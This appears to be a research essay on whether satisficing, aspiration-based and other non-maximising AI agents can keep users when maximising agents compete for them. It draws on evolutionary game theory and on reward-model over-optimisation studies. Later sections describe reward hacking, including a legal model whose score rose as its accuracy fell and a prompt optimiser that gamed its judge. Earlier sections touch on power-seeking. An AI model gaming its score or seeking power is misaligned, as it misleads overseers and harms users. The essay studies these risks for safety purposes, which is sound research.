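# Can non-maximising AI agents keep their users when maximising agents compete for them?

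## What are non-maximising agents, and what would it mean for them to survive?

In most theories of artificial agents, a designer writes down an objective, a number that measures how well things are going, and the agent looks for the action that maximises the expected value of that number. A non-maximising agent chooses its actions in some other way. It may stop looking once it has found an acceptable option, or it may aim for a range of outcomes and treat everything inside the range as equally good. AI safety researchers have proposed several such designs, mainly because they fear what a powerful system might do in pursuit of a slightly wrong objective. Far fewer people have studied whether these agents could keep their users than whether they are safe.

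Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project on these designs, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Its call for volunteers, *SatisfIA*, describes a household butler. The user asks it for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, ready within ten minutes, for at most a dollar's worth of resources, with at least a 95% chance of success. The contrasting instruction is to make as much tea as possible, as fast and as cheaply as possible, with the greatest possible chance of success.

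Suppose two neighbouring households each have a butler. The first household's butler is restrained and makes a decent cup of tea in nine minutes for 90 cents. The butler next door makes tea in four minutes for 30 cents. If the neighbours compare times and prices, the first household has a reason to switch. That reason is weaker if the household only wants a hot cup within ten minutes, and it may prefer to keep its butler if the faster one lowers the water pressure for the whole street. Whether users switch depends on what they can see, what they care about and who is harmed by the faster tea.

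### Types of agent

A maximising agent decides what to do by searching for the action with the highest expected value of some objective. The term "non-maximising" covers every other agent, including some that have little in common.

A satisficing agent stops searching once an option reaches a set level of acceptability. If its objective is the amount of tea and its threshold is 100 ml, it takes the first plan it finds that yields 100 ml or more. An aspiration-based agent has the goal of bringing some quantity into a desired range, and it has no objective of which more is better. For the butler above, 160 ml is as much a failure as 90 ml. (Economists also speak of an aspiration level, meaning the payoff at or above which a decision-maker is content and does not change what it does. People can have aspiration levels as well as machines.)

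Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the aspiration-based agent a mathematical form. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Every step changes one or more metrics, such as volume or cost, and the agent adds these changes up into a list of totals, τ. The user supplies an aspiration set A, a convex region of acceptable values. A policy π fulfils the aspiration if the expected totals under that policy lie in the region:

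E[τ | π] ∈ A.

Their example is a shopping trip for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, at an average of no more than a euro each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the aspiration set is {(o, a, c): o, a ≥ 0; c ≤ o + a = 10}. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score, because the set already defines which trade-offs the user accepts.

With a single metric, the agent begins each step by working out, for every available action, the interval of expected totals it could still reach after taking it. It then picks one action freely, perhaps for safety. If that action would make the expected total too high, the agent adds a second action that would lower the total, and chooses randomly between the two with probabilities that bring the average back into the desired range. It then sets a new desired range for the next step and repeats.

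The guarantee applies only to the average outcome. A butler that pours nothing half the time and 250 ml the other half fulfils an aspiration for an expected 125 ml without ever pouring close to that amount. Dima and colleagues discuss two ways to reduce this problem. The agent could prefer actions that keep the variance of the total small, or the user could state the aspiration as a probability that some event occurs, which is how the butler's 95% clause would be expressed.

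Heitzig has explained in online discussion that the chance of success this clause requires should also be well below 100%. Otherwise the agent would have to keep raising its probability of success. A butler that had to be certain of delivering tea, for example, might post a guard on the kettle, and it would then be maximising again.

In this framework, an agent starts as a satisficer if the top of its desired range equals the highest total that any policy could reach, since its goal is then "at least this much". It may not remain one, because the algorithm shrinks the range as it runs and the top can fall below that maximum.

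SatisfIA's website nevertheless distinguishes the two ideas. A satisficing agent still has an objective of which more is better, but it stops partway. The project is concerned about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent that only partly increases a faulty measure can still exploit the fault. As an alternative, the website describes a climate-managing system whose task is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise a complicated function of temperature and GDP. The tea example shows the difference, since the goal "at least 100 ml" allows a bathtub full. A range seems to offer less protection when the measure itself is bad, because an agent can bring a faulty thermometer's reading into a range about as easily as it can push the reading up.

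Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another design, the quantilizer, which MIRI described in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses a base distribution over actions, such as the things a human might do, weighted by how likely a human is to do them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top n%. The random draw limits the damage because an agent that draws from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, or a hundred times if it draws from the top 1%.

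Experts do not quite agree on how to classify quantilizers. Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, list them among designs that do not aim at a maximum, but in a forum exchange Heitzig called them optimisers of a modified reward function. Under the definition above, a quantilizer is non-maximising because it never searches for the single best action, though higher scores on its objective still count as better.

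The same holds for Heitzig's more recent designs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) do give the agent an objective, which is roughly a measure of how many different goals people can attain, with extra weight for the people with the least power. The agent maximises this measure "softly", which means it chooses better actions with higher probability, and a sharpness parameter sets how much higher. If two actions score losses of 1 and 2 on the scale in the 2025 paper, the agent takes the better one two times in three at sharpness 1 and 32 times in 33 at sharpness 5. With unlimited sharpness it would become a maximiser, so Heitzig and Potham keep the parameter finite to avoid the risks of over-optimisation. These agents are non-maximising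 in the strict sense but not aspiration-based, so findings about one kind of agent may not apply to the other.

### Why anyone would want an agent that holds back

The case for restraint starts from how hard it is to write down what people want. MIRI's announcement gives the examples of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it crashes the market, and a system told to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by increasing some other terminal illness. In both cases the objective leaves out something people want, and the system exploits the omission in pursuit of the highest value.

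Heitzig argues that nobody can expect to specify welfare almost perfectly for a machine, because welfare theorists have tried for centuries to define it and still disagree. A powerful agent that optimises a less accurate specification can bring about a very bad world. He concludes that powerful agents should not optimise any objective, though he thinks this is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

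Heitzig's critics reply that the danger comes from mismatched goals rather than from maximisation. They argue that a competent agent with the wrong goals does harm even if it stops short of the extreme, and that a world that is one-tenth paperclips would be little better than one made entirely of them. Heitzig responds that people might survive the loss of a tenth of the world. He accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he has not yet seen a formal argument that non-maximisers would seek it as readily as maximisers do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) partly supports the critics, arguing that an AI system that runs on learned habits and heuristics may not pursue any final goal without limit but could still seek power in dangerous ways. MIRI adds that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

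So the safety benefit is plausible but incomplete. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that agents which look for good strategies rather than the best ones are less likely to find extraordinary plans, and that this reduces the benefits of advanced AI as well as the risks. Users are the first to notice the missing benefits. If they leave for a maximising rival, the safer design protects nobody, even if its mathematics is sound.

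### The objection that everything maximises something

One might doubt that there is a distinction between maximising and non-maximising agents, because any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, since some utility function gives its highest score to exactly those twitches. The point is familiar in economics. *The roots of rationality* describes an economic conception of rationality on which choices that satisfy certain consistency axioms count as maximising a stable preference ordering, whatever process produced them.

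Heitzig concedes that any deterministic program can be described as maximising some function, and he shows how to construct one. For a program P that turns an input x into an output P(x), we can define a function f(x, y) that equals 1 if y = P(x) and 0 otherwise. P(x) is then always the y that maximises f(x, y). For example, a butler that pours 120 ml maximises a function that equals 1 for pouring 120 ml and 0 for anything else.

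He replies that a maximiser starts with a function, searches for its highest point and acts on the result, whereas in the construction somebody fits the function to the action afterwards. Two programs can therefore behave identically although only one of them maximises anything. For this reason, his team's definition of a maximiser requires the decision procedure to contain an optimisation algorithm that takes the function as an input. Without that condition, every agent would count as a maximiser. Similarly, an observer can often find a reward function that a trained policy happens to maximise, but this does not show that training searched for that function's maximum.

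The reply seems right, at least for comparing agents in a market. If tea becomes cheaper, a butler that maximises quantity will pour more of it, and a butler with a range will keep pouring 120 ml. Someone who knows their decision procedures can predict this difference, while a function fitted afterwards can only record it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same mathematical fact on the opposite side, to argue that theorems about rational choice do not prove that advanced AI will be dangerously goal-directed. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* condenses his argument into two premises, that every behaviour maximises some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but holds that Shah misses an important connection between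 consistent choice and goal-directed behaviour.

A stronger version of the objection, which *There are no coherence theorems* describes in order to dispute, matters more for survival. According to this argument, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than another available strategy. Since advanced agents will avoid such strategies, the argument goes, they will look like maximisers. The usual example is an agent that would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can lead it through this cycle repeatedly and take three pennies each time.

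If non-maximising agents lost value in this way, their users would be poorer than their neighbours and would find out. But the butler with a range wastes nothing by its own standard when it pours 120 ml instead of 150 ml, and it wastes something for its user only if the user would have liked the larger cup. Heitzig adds that inconsistent preferences cost money only to an agent that acts on them every time, like an automaton. The objection then depends on how much a given user loses in a given task, which is a practical question that no theorem about consistency can settle in general.

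### Stopping early, sparing others and saving effort

Few models include direct competition between a satisficing AI system and a maximising one. Much of the evidence comes from economic theory and from models of selfish, approval-seeking or harmful agents, and the sense in which an agent is non-maximising varies between these models.

A satisficer stops at good enough, and an aspiration-based butler does the same but adds an upper limit. The user gives up whatever lies beyond the satisficer's threshold or the butler's range, which may be a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the user values it.

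Limiting harm to others may disadvantage an agent's own user. A butler that leaves enough water for the neighbours may serve its user more slowly, while the benefit goes to people who did not choose the butler. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a strategic game and show that when every agent maximises for its own stakeholder, the game can settle into an equilibrium that is bad for the group. Any one user who adopts a considerate agent then bears that disadvantage alone. This restraint does not require a non-maximising procedure, since a designer can include the neighbours' water in the objective that the agent maximises.

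An agent can also limit how much it calculates. Working out the best action takes time, computing power and information, and a butler that repeats yesterday's tea recipe saves all three. Its user may be better off than a neighbour with a maximising butler, because the saving can outweigh a slightly worse cup of tea.

Results about one kind of restraint therefore do not transfer to another without further argument. A proof that a rule of thumb that takes little computation can beat heavy optimisation is no evidence that an agent will do well if it calculates just as much as a maximiser and then declines the best action it has found. Similarly, the failure of considerate agents in some social dilemmas is no evidence against a satisficer whose user was always content with 100 ml.

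### What counts as survival

People adopt agents, and users do the learning and switching, so comparing competing agents to competing animals can mislead. Users often switch through social learning, which means that they change their choice after observing what others chose and how well it worked for them. They are guided by the payoff they get from an agent, as far as they can perceive and report it. They may never consider damage that affects someone else or takes years to appear.

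In a town of a thousand households, each household owns one of the two butlers. If every household ends up with the same type, the population has reached fixation and the other type is extinct. Fixation is permanent when users only ever copy one another, because nobody is left to copy the lost type from. If the town settles at, say, 700 maximising butlers and 300 restrained ones, and tends to return to those numbers after a small disturbance, the two types coexist.

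Slow decline is harder to recognise. The restrained butler might lose five households a year, and the results of a survey in any one year would look much like coexistence. Theorists count slow decline as defeat, but in practice a decline that would take sixty years may matter little for a technology that manufacturers replace every two or three.

A design's survival can depend as much on its starting share of users as on the design itself. In some models, the restrained butler keeps the town's households if it starts with most of them, but loses them all if it starts with only a few. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting shares from which the population moves to that outcome in the long run. If the outcome in which a design survives has a small basin, the design could be stable once established but never get established.

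Heitzig's research agenda for his laboratory, which he last revised in April 2024, covers questions of this kind. It proposes studying the states in which mixed populations of optimising and non-optimising agents settle, the basins of attraction of those states, their resilience to shocks, and the tipping points at which a small change moves the population to a different state. It also proposes designing non-optimising strategies that are evolutionarily stable, so that rivals cannot displace them, and that cooperate to punish agents which optimise. The formal results of Dima and colleagues concern a single agent acting alone.

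## How does copying among users decide which agent spreads?

A search found no published model in which satisficing or aspiration-based AI agents compete with maximising ones among users who copy one another, although Heitzig proposed such work in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*. The website of his current working group at the Potsdam Institute (PIK), *Behavioural Game Theory and Interacting Agents*, lists evolutionarily stable strategies and non-maximising decision algorithms as separate topics. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) ask when selection favours cautious AI agents over overconfident ones, but leave the question open.

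Evolutionary game theory provides a baseline. It studies how successful strategies spread through a population by reproduction or imitation, and several researchers now apply it to people who choose AI tools. The simplest model has two types of agent and a fixed number of users, each with one agent. Any two users are equally likely to meet. Everyone with the same type of agent gets the same payoff, however many others have it.

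Suppose a hundred households each have a butler. A satisficing butler gives its household a payoff of 0.9, and a maximising butler gives 1.0. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a gap.

### The copying rule

Now and then a household reconsiders its butler. It meets another household at random and they compare payoffs. If both own the same type, nothing changes. If they own different types, the household that is reconsidering copies the other with probability

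p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_peer − π_own))).

Here π_peer and π_own are the two payoffs, and β is the selection intensity, which cannot be negative. This is the Fermi rule, which *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) credits to Szabó and Tőke (1998) and Traulsen and colleagues (2006). That paper applied the rule in a simulation of 500 players who learned using an aspiration level and copied each other's learning parameters. These aspiration-based learners competed with one another, not with maximisers.

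If β is zero, payoffs have no influence, and a user who meets someone with the other type of agent switches with probability 0.5. If β is very large, users almost always switch to an agent with a higher payoff and almost never to one with a lower payoff. At β = 1, a household with a satisficing butler that meets a household with a maximising one switches with probability 0.525, and the reverse switch has probability 0.475. A single comparison therefore puts the satisficing butler at only a slight disadvantage.

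The effect of a given β depends on the units of payoff. If the households measured their payoffs in hundredths, they would be 90 and 100, and at β = 1 the worse-off household would copy its neighbour with a probability above 0.9999. "Weak selection" therefore means that β multiplied by the payoff gap is small.

With a finite β, users sometimes copy an agent with a lower payoff. This crudely represents how people misjudge how well their neighbours are doing, or switch for reasons unrelated to performance. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, interpret β as a measure of how rational people are when they revise their choices.

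Other papers use different copying rules. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who decide whether to work with AI after seeing how well their peers do. He replaces the S-curve with a straight line, so the probability of copying is 1/2 + (β/2)(π_peer − π_own). The Fermi rule has the same form when payoff differences are small. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) describes a stricter rule, pairwise proportional imitation, in which users copy only peers who do better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Under that rule, no household in the example would ever switch from a maximising butler to a satisficing one.

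Users usually copy one another's choice of product, and they may know little about how it makes decisions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) presents a simulation in which 512 users with AI assistants imitate one another by the Fermi rule. Users can tell a peer which model they use, what general attitude they have asked it to take and roughly how satisfied they are, but they cannot pass on the assistant's strategy because they typically do not know it. In such a population, nobody selects for or against satisficing itself. A satisficing agent gains or loses users only through the payoffs they notice and whatever else the product includes.

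### A very large population

Let x be the share of users who have the satisficing agent. The share can change only when a user with one type meets a user with the other. If every user reconsiders once per round on average, a fraction x(1 − x) of users in each round are satisficing users who meet a maximising peer, and an equal fraction are maximising users who meet a satisficing peer. The two flows differ only in the probability of copying. Subtracting one from the other gives

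dx/dt = x(1 − x) · tanh(β(π_S − π_M)/2),

where π_S and π_M are the payoffs from the satisficing and the maximising agent. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same sign as the number inside it and is almost equal to that number when it is small. For small gaps the equation therefore becomes

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) · x(1 − x)(π_S − π_M).

This is the replicator equation for two types. Lambiotte derives an equation of the same form for the spread of AI use, and pairwise proportional imitation also leads to it, so the result does not depend on the exact copying rule.

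The direction of change depends only on which agent has the higher payoff. With payoffs of 0.9 for the satisficing agent and 1.0 for the maximising one, the satisficing share falls towards zero from every starting point except 100%. A satisficing butler that starts in 99% of households declines just as surely as one that starts in 1%, but takes longer to lose its users.

The decline can still be slow. At β = 1, the ratio of satisficing to maximising users shrinks by about 5% per round. A satisficing butler that starts with half of all households falls to 10% after 44 rounds and to 1% after 92. The fall to 10% takes nearly four years if households reconsider once a month, and 44 years if they reconsider once a year. At β = 10, it takes fewer than five rounds.

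*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, describes selection intensity as the speed at which agents take up their peers' successful behaviours, or at which users adopt and discard agents. This is the reading that matters for survival in a market. It also fits the replicator equation, where any selection intensity β above zero leads to the same outcome and a larger β reaches it sooner.

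How fast an agent spreads depends on how often users reconsider their choice and how strongly payoffs sway them when they do. A household that reviews its agent every week but then chooses almost at random will switch often while putting very little selective pressure on either design. In the baseline model, the frequency of reviews changes only how long the process takes. The weight users give to payoffs can also change which agent wins, though this shows only in populations small enough for luck to matter.

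### A hundred households

In a finite population, the worse agent can win through a run of chance decisions. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard calculation of this probability for a model in which people copy one another's bargaining strategies. The same calculation applies directly when users copy one another's choice of agent.

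Suppose k of N households have the satisficing butler. In each step one household reconsiders and meets one peer. The probability that the number of satisficing butlers rises by one is

T⁺(k) = ((N − k)/N) · (k/N) · 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)),

where Δ = π_M − π_S is the gap, here 0.1. The three factors are the chance that the household reconsidering has a maximising butler, the chance that it meets a satisficing one, and the chance that it copies. The probability of a fall by one, T⁻(k), has the same first two factors in the opposite order, and its third is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). When we divide one by the other, the shares cancel:

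T⁻(k)/T⁺(k) = exp(βΔ).

At β = 1 this ratio is 1.105, so a loss is about 10% more likely than a gain at every step, however many satisficing butlers there currently are. The satisficing butler is like a gambler who plays a slightly unfair game until they have lost everything or won all the chips on the table.

The fixation probability ρ is the chance that a type which starts with a single user ends up with all of them. Song and colleagues give the general formula:

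ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} Π_{j=1}^{i} T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)).

Since the ratio here is always the same number r = exp(βΔ), the sum is a geometric series, and the formula simplifies to

ρ = (r − 1)/(r^N − 1).

For a type that starts with k users instead of one, the numerator becomes r^k − 1.

With N = 100 and β = 1, r^N is e^10, or about 22,026. A single satisficing butler therefore takes over the hundred households with probability 0.105/22,025, or about one in 209,000. If the two types of butler had equal payoffs, a case called neutral drift, the chance would be one in a hundred, because each butler would be equally likely to be the one whose type eventually fills the population.

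A satisficing butler that starts with 50 households has a better chance of taking over, but the chance is still only 0.0067. The table gives results for other selection intensities and starting numbers, all with payoffs of 0.9 and 1.0.

| Selection intensity β | Chance that a satisficing user copies a maximising peer | Satisficing agent takes over from 1 user | From 50 users | From 90 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
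| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.50025 | 0.0095 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.5025 | 0.0058 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.0000048 | 0.0067 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.731 | below 10⁻⁴³ | below 10⁻²¹ | 0.000045 |

I think the row for β = 1 is the most instructive because the individual decisions are so close to coin tosses.

A bias of 2.5 percentage points against the satisficing butler at each meeting adds up over thousands of meetings. Even if the butler starts with 90 of the 100 households, it has less than an even chance of prevailing. It needs to start with at least 94 to have a better than even chance.

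Being established also gives satisficing butlers little protection against maximising ones. A single maximising butler that arrives among 99 satisficing ones has a 9.5% chance of taking over. After ten separate arrivals, the chance that one of them has taken over is about 63%.

### When is selection weak?

At β = 0.01 the disadvantage almost vanishes. A single satisficing butler then takes over with probability 0.0095, against 0.01 under neutral drift, and from half the households its chance is 0.49. It would be a mistake to conclude that a β of 0.01 makes a market safe for satisficing agents, because the outcome also depends on the number of users. From an equal split, the satisficing agent wins with probability

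1 / (1 + exp(βΔN/2)),

so what counts is the product of selection intensity, payoff gap and population size. With 10,000 households in place of 100, a β of 0.01 gives the same 0.0067 as a β of 1 did before. In a market of a million users who all compare notes with one another, selection would count as weak only if β times the gap were around one in a million or less. Chance may save an inferior agent within a small firm or a village, but hardly in a mass market.

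Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure selection intensity empirically, though the values are typically specific to one population and one domain. An estimate from students in a laboratory game would therefore be of little use for predicting how companies choose coding assistants.

In the fairness model of Song and colleagues, the influence of AI agents on people can depend heavily on the strength of selection, β. The model studies AI agents with fixed, fair behaviour rather than satisficing agents. One hundred human proposers each offer a partner either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and one hundred human receivers decide whether to accept. The people copy successful members of their own group. At β = 0.1, a single AI receiver that rejects every low offer is enough to bring both human groups to full fairness, but at β = 100 it takes about 58. At that strength, AI proposers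 that always make fair offers no longer have any effect.

Selection intensity, β, may also change over time. Couto and colleagues modelled players who compare their payoff with what another strategy would have earned them, and let β evolve. It rises without limit in many prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but settles at a finite value in many snowdrift games, where each player would rather leave a shared task to the other. In one example, a player with β = 5 earned 0.86 while its opponent with β = 15 earned 0.52, because the less responsive player got its preferred outcome more often.

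Households in the baseline model don't face this kind of strategic contest when they choose a butler. A household that pays closer attention to payoffs will have the better butler more of the time, so it has good reason to become more attentive. Weak selection therefore seems unlikely to protect a satisficing agent in the long run, unless comparing agents is expensive or difficult.

### When users sometimes choose at random

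Real users sometimes adopt an agent without copying anyone, because they try it on a whim or it comes with a new phone, so a type that has died out can return. Modellers call this mutation or exploration, and represent it by a small probability μ that a user reconsidering their choice ignores everyone else.

Lambiotte's users then pick one of the two options at random. (In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), they switch to the other option for certain, so the same μ moves twice as many people.) Adding his version to the large-population equation gives

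dx/dt = μ(1/2 − x) + (1 − μ) · x(1 − x) · tanh(β(π_S − π_M)/2).

The new first term pulls the population towards an even split, and the second pulls it towards the agent with the higher payoff. At β = 1 and μ = 0.02, the two terms balance when 16% of households have the satisficing butler. Lowering μ to 0.001 reduces that share to about 1%, and raising β to 10 with μ at 0.02 reduces it to about 2%.

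The two designs coexist, but the satisficing butler holds its 16% only because new households switch to it at random as fast as others abandon it. This random switching does keep the weaker design available, so if conditions change and it begins to benefit users more than its rival does, it can spread again from the users it has left.

Song and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, where random switches are so rare that one type always takes over before the next switch. The population then spends nearly all its time with a single type and occasionally jumps to the other. For the butlers at β = 1, the probability of takeover is 0.0000048 for satisficing and 0.095 for maximising, so the hundred households spend about 20,000 times as long with all maximising butlers as with all satisficing ones. At β = 0.01, they would all have satisficing butlers about 48% of the time.

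### What would have to be different

When the payoff gap is fixed and users copy according to payoffs, the agent with the lower payoff nearly always loses all its users except a few who adopt it at random, unless selection is weak for the size of the population. A satisficing agent can keep more users than this only if the baseline model is wrong about which agent has the higher payoff, whether the gap stays constant, what users observe, or how they switch.

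In the model, satisficing is a disadvantage only because the satisficing butler gives its household a lower payoff. If its payoff were 1.0 and the maximising butler's 0.9, perhaps because its savings on computation outweighed its worse tea, every result above would hold with the names exchanged, and the satisficing butler would win from an equal split with probability 0.993. A smaller gap also helps the satisficing butler. If households barely notice the difference and its payoff is 0.99 against 1.0, then at β = 1 its chance of winning from an equal split is 0.38, the same as in the table's row for β = 0.1. The model assumes that a satisficing agent gives its user a lower payoff, but whether it really does is an empirical question.

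The gap may also change as the population does. Maximising agents could get in each other's way as they become common, which would shrink or reverse their advantage. Payoffs can also depend on the past. Lambiotte's model shows how strong that effect can be, although it compares working with AI to working without it. In the version without crowding, AI-assisted work gives a fixed benefit b. Unassisted work gives a benefit equal to the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 while they rely on AI.

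A population of experts takes up AI only if b exceeds 1. Once everyone relies on AI, a person who gives it up starts with almost no skill, so peers see little reason to follow. If skills adapt one-fifth as fast as people reconsider their choice, the population returns to unassisted work only if b drops below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, both universal use and universal abstention are stable, so a temporary period of low prices can leave a population locked into AI use after prices rise again. If a maximising agent likewise left its users less able to manage with a satisficing one, the satisficing agent might fail to win them back even after it had become the better choice for a new user. The same mechanism could also protect a satisficing agent that attracted users first.

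Users in the baseline model see each other's payoffs accurately, but real users may hear only a rough report of satisfaction. A peer's payoff can also be a bad guide to one's own. Users in Lambiotte's model do not anticipate their payoff after switching, so a person who has lost their skills may copy a successful expert and then earn far less than the expert. Inaccurate comparisons can favour either agent. Random errors weaken selection and so help the agent with the lower payoff, while a consistent bias, such as a tendency to notice speed more than side effects, changes the payoff gap that users perceive.

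Finally, users may decide whether to switch by comparing their results with their own aspirations rather than with a random peer's results. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) contrasts imitation with this kind of learning, which requires less information about other people. A household that changes its butler only when dissatisfied, and is satisfied with anything above 0.8, would keep the satisficing butler even if a neighbour's butler made better tea.

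## How well does a non-maximising agent serve its user?

In the copying model, a household is assumed to get a payoff of 0.9 from a satisficing butler and 1.0 from a maximising one. In reality, the satisficing butler could serve its household just as well or better, because a maximising agent pursues the objective its designers managed to write down, which is rarely exactly what the user wants.

Suppose the maker of the maximising butler can't measure how much people enjoy their tea, and instead has the butler maximise a score that predicts how a household would rate each cup. The maker fitted the score to ordinary cups, most of which tasted better with a little sugar, so the score keeps rising as the butler adds a fifth and a sixth spoonful. This is over-optimisation, where increasing a measurable stand-in beyond some point gives the user less of what they wanted.

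### A score that rises while the tea gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and used the gold model's scores as the measure of the answers' true value.

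They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For best-of-n, the true value followed the formula

true value = d(a − b·d).

Here d, the amount of optimisation, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original model. The coefficient a sets how fast the true value rises at first, and b sets how soon errors in the score start to reduce it. For reinforcement learning the formula was d(a − b·log d), which also rises and then falls.

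With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5, where the true value is 2.5. The table assumes the score equals d, since Gao and colleagues found that scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

| Optimisation d | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A maximiser that pushes on to d = 9 yields 0.9. A restrained agent does better if it stops anywhere between d = 1 and d = 9, so it doesn't have to find the peak. If it stops at d = 0.5, however, its user would be better off with the maximiser.

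These coefficients illustrate the shape of the curve but not its scale. With best-of-n, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion candidate answers, whereas the experiments went up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. In real systems, where the peak falls depends on how good the score is. Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more data gave better true values and less over-optimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

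An imprecise score alone does not make the true value fall. If the score is the true value plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation partly selects for lucky noise, but the true value still rises. When the noise varies as much as the true value does, each extra point of score adds half a point of true value. The true value falls only if the errors are larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers, as they are with the sugar.

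Best-of-n sampling is a limited form of maximising agent, since it picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. But in reinforcement learning the search happens during training, and the finished model may not search for anything. Much of the evidence on over-optimisation is therefore about how strongly developers optimise a system for a score, and it applies only by analogy to how an agent itself makes decisions.

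### Does it still happen?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of over-optimisation outside Gao's setup, in some newer training methods that learn directly from preferences and have no separate reward model to exploit. Long answers are a well-known way to inflate a score, but penalising them did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

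Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the smaller reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They wanted to know how far optimisation pays when developers have a given amount of feedback. In their theory, the gain over the original model is at most about

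σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the amount of optimisation (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, more optimisation can help. Once K passes log(pM), the score has no more information to offer, and further optimisation risks exploiting its errors.

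Gains grow slowly with feedback because they depend on its logarithm. If p is 1, increasing the feedback from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful amount of optimisation, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises the greatest possible gain by about 40%. The best true values in the experiments closely followed the predicted square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peak of each curve, so their results show where the peak lies but not how steeply the true value falls beyond it. Their judge, like Gao's, was a model.

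*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. On 320 held-out examples, training lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points, turning 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence from the starting model was still very small, so a developer using it to decide when to stop training would have had little warning.

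Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a milder case from a working system, in which an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a model that looks for defects. A second model judged the first model's explanations, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt adopted wording that the judge tended to pass. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so the extra optimisation would have neither helped nor harmed users.

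Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and related methods and under certain assumptions, the true value changes direction at most once as the agent optimises the score more. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it only falls, the best agent does not optimise the score at all. If it falls and then rises, stopping halfway could be the worst choice.

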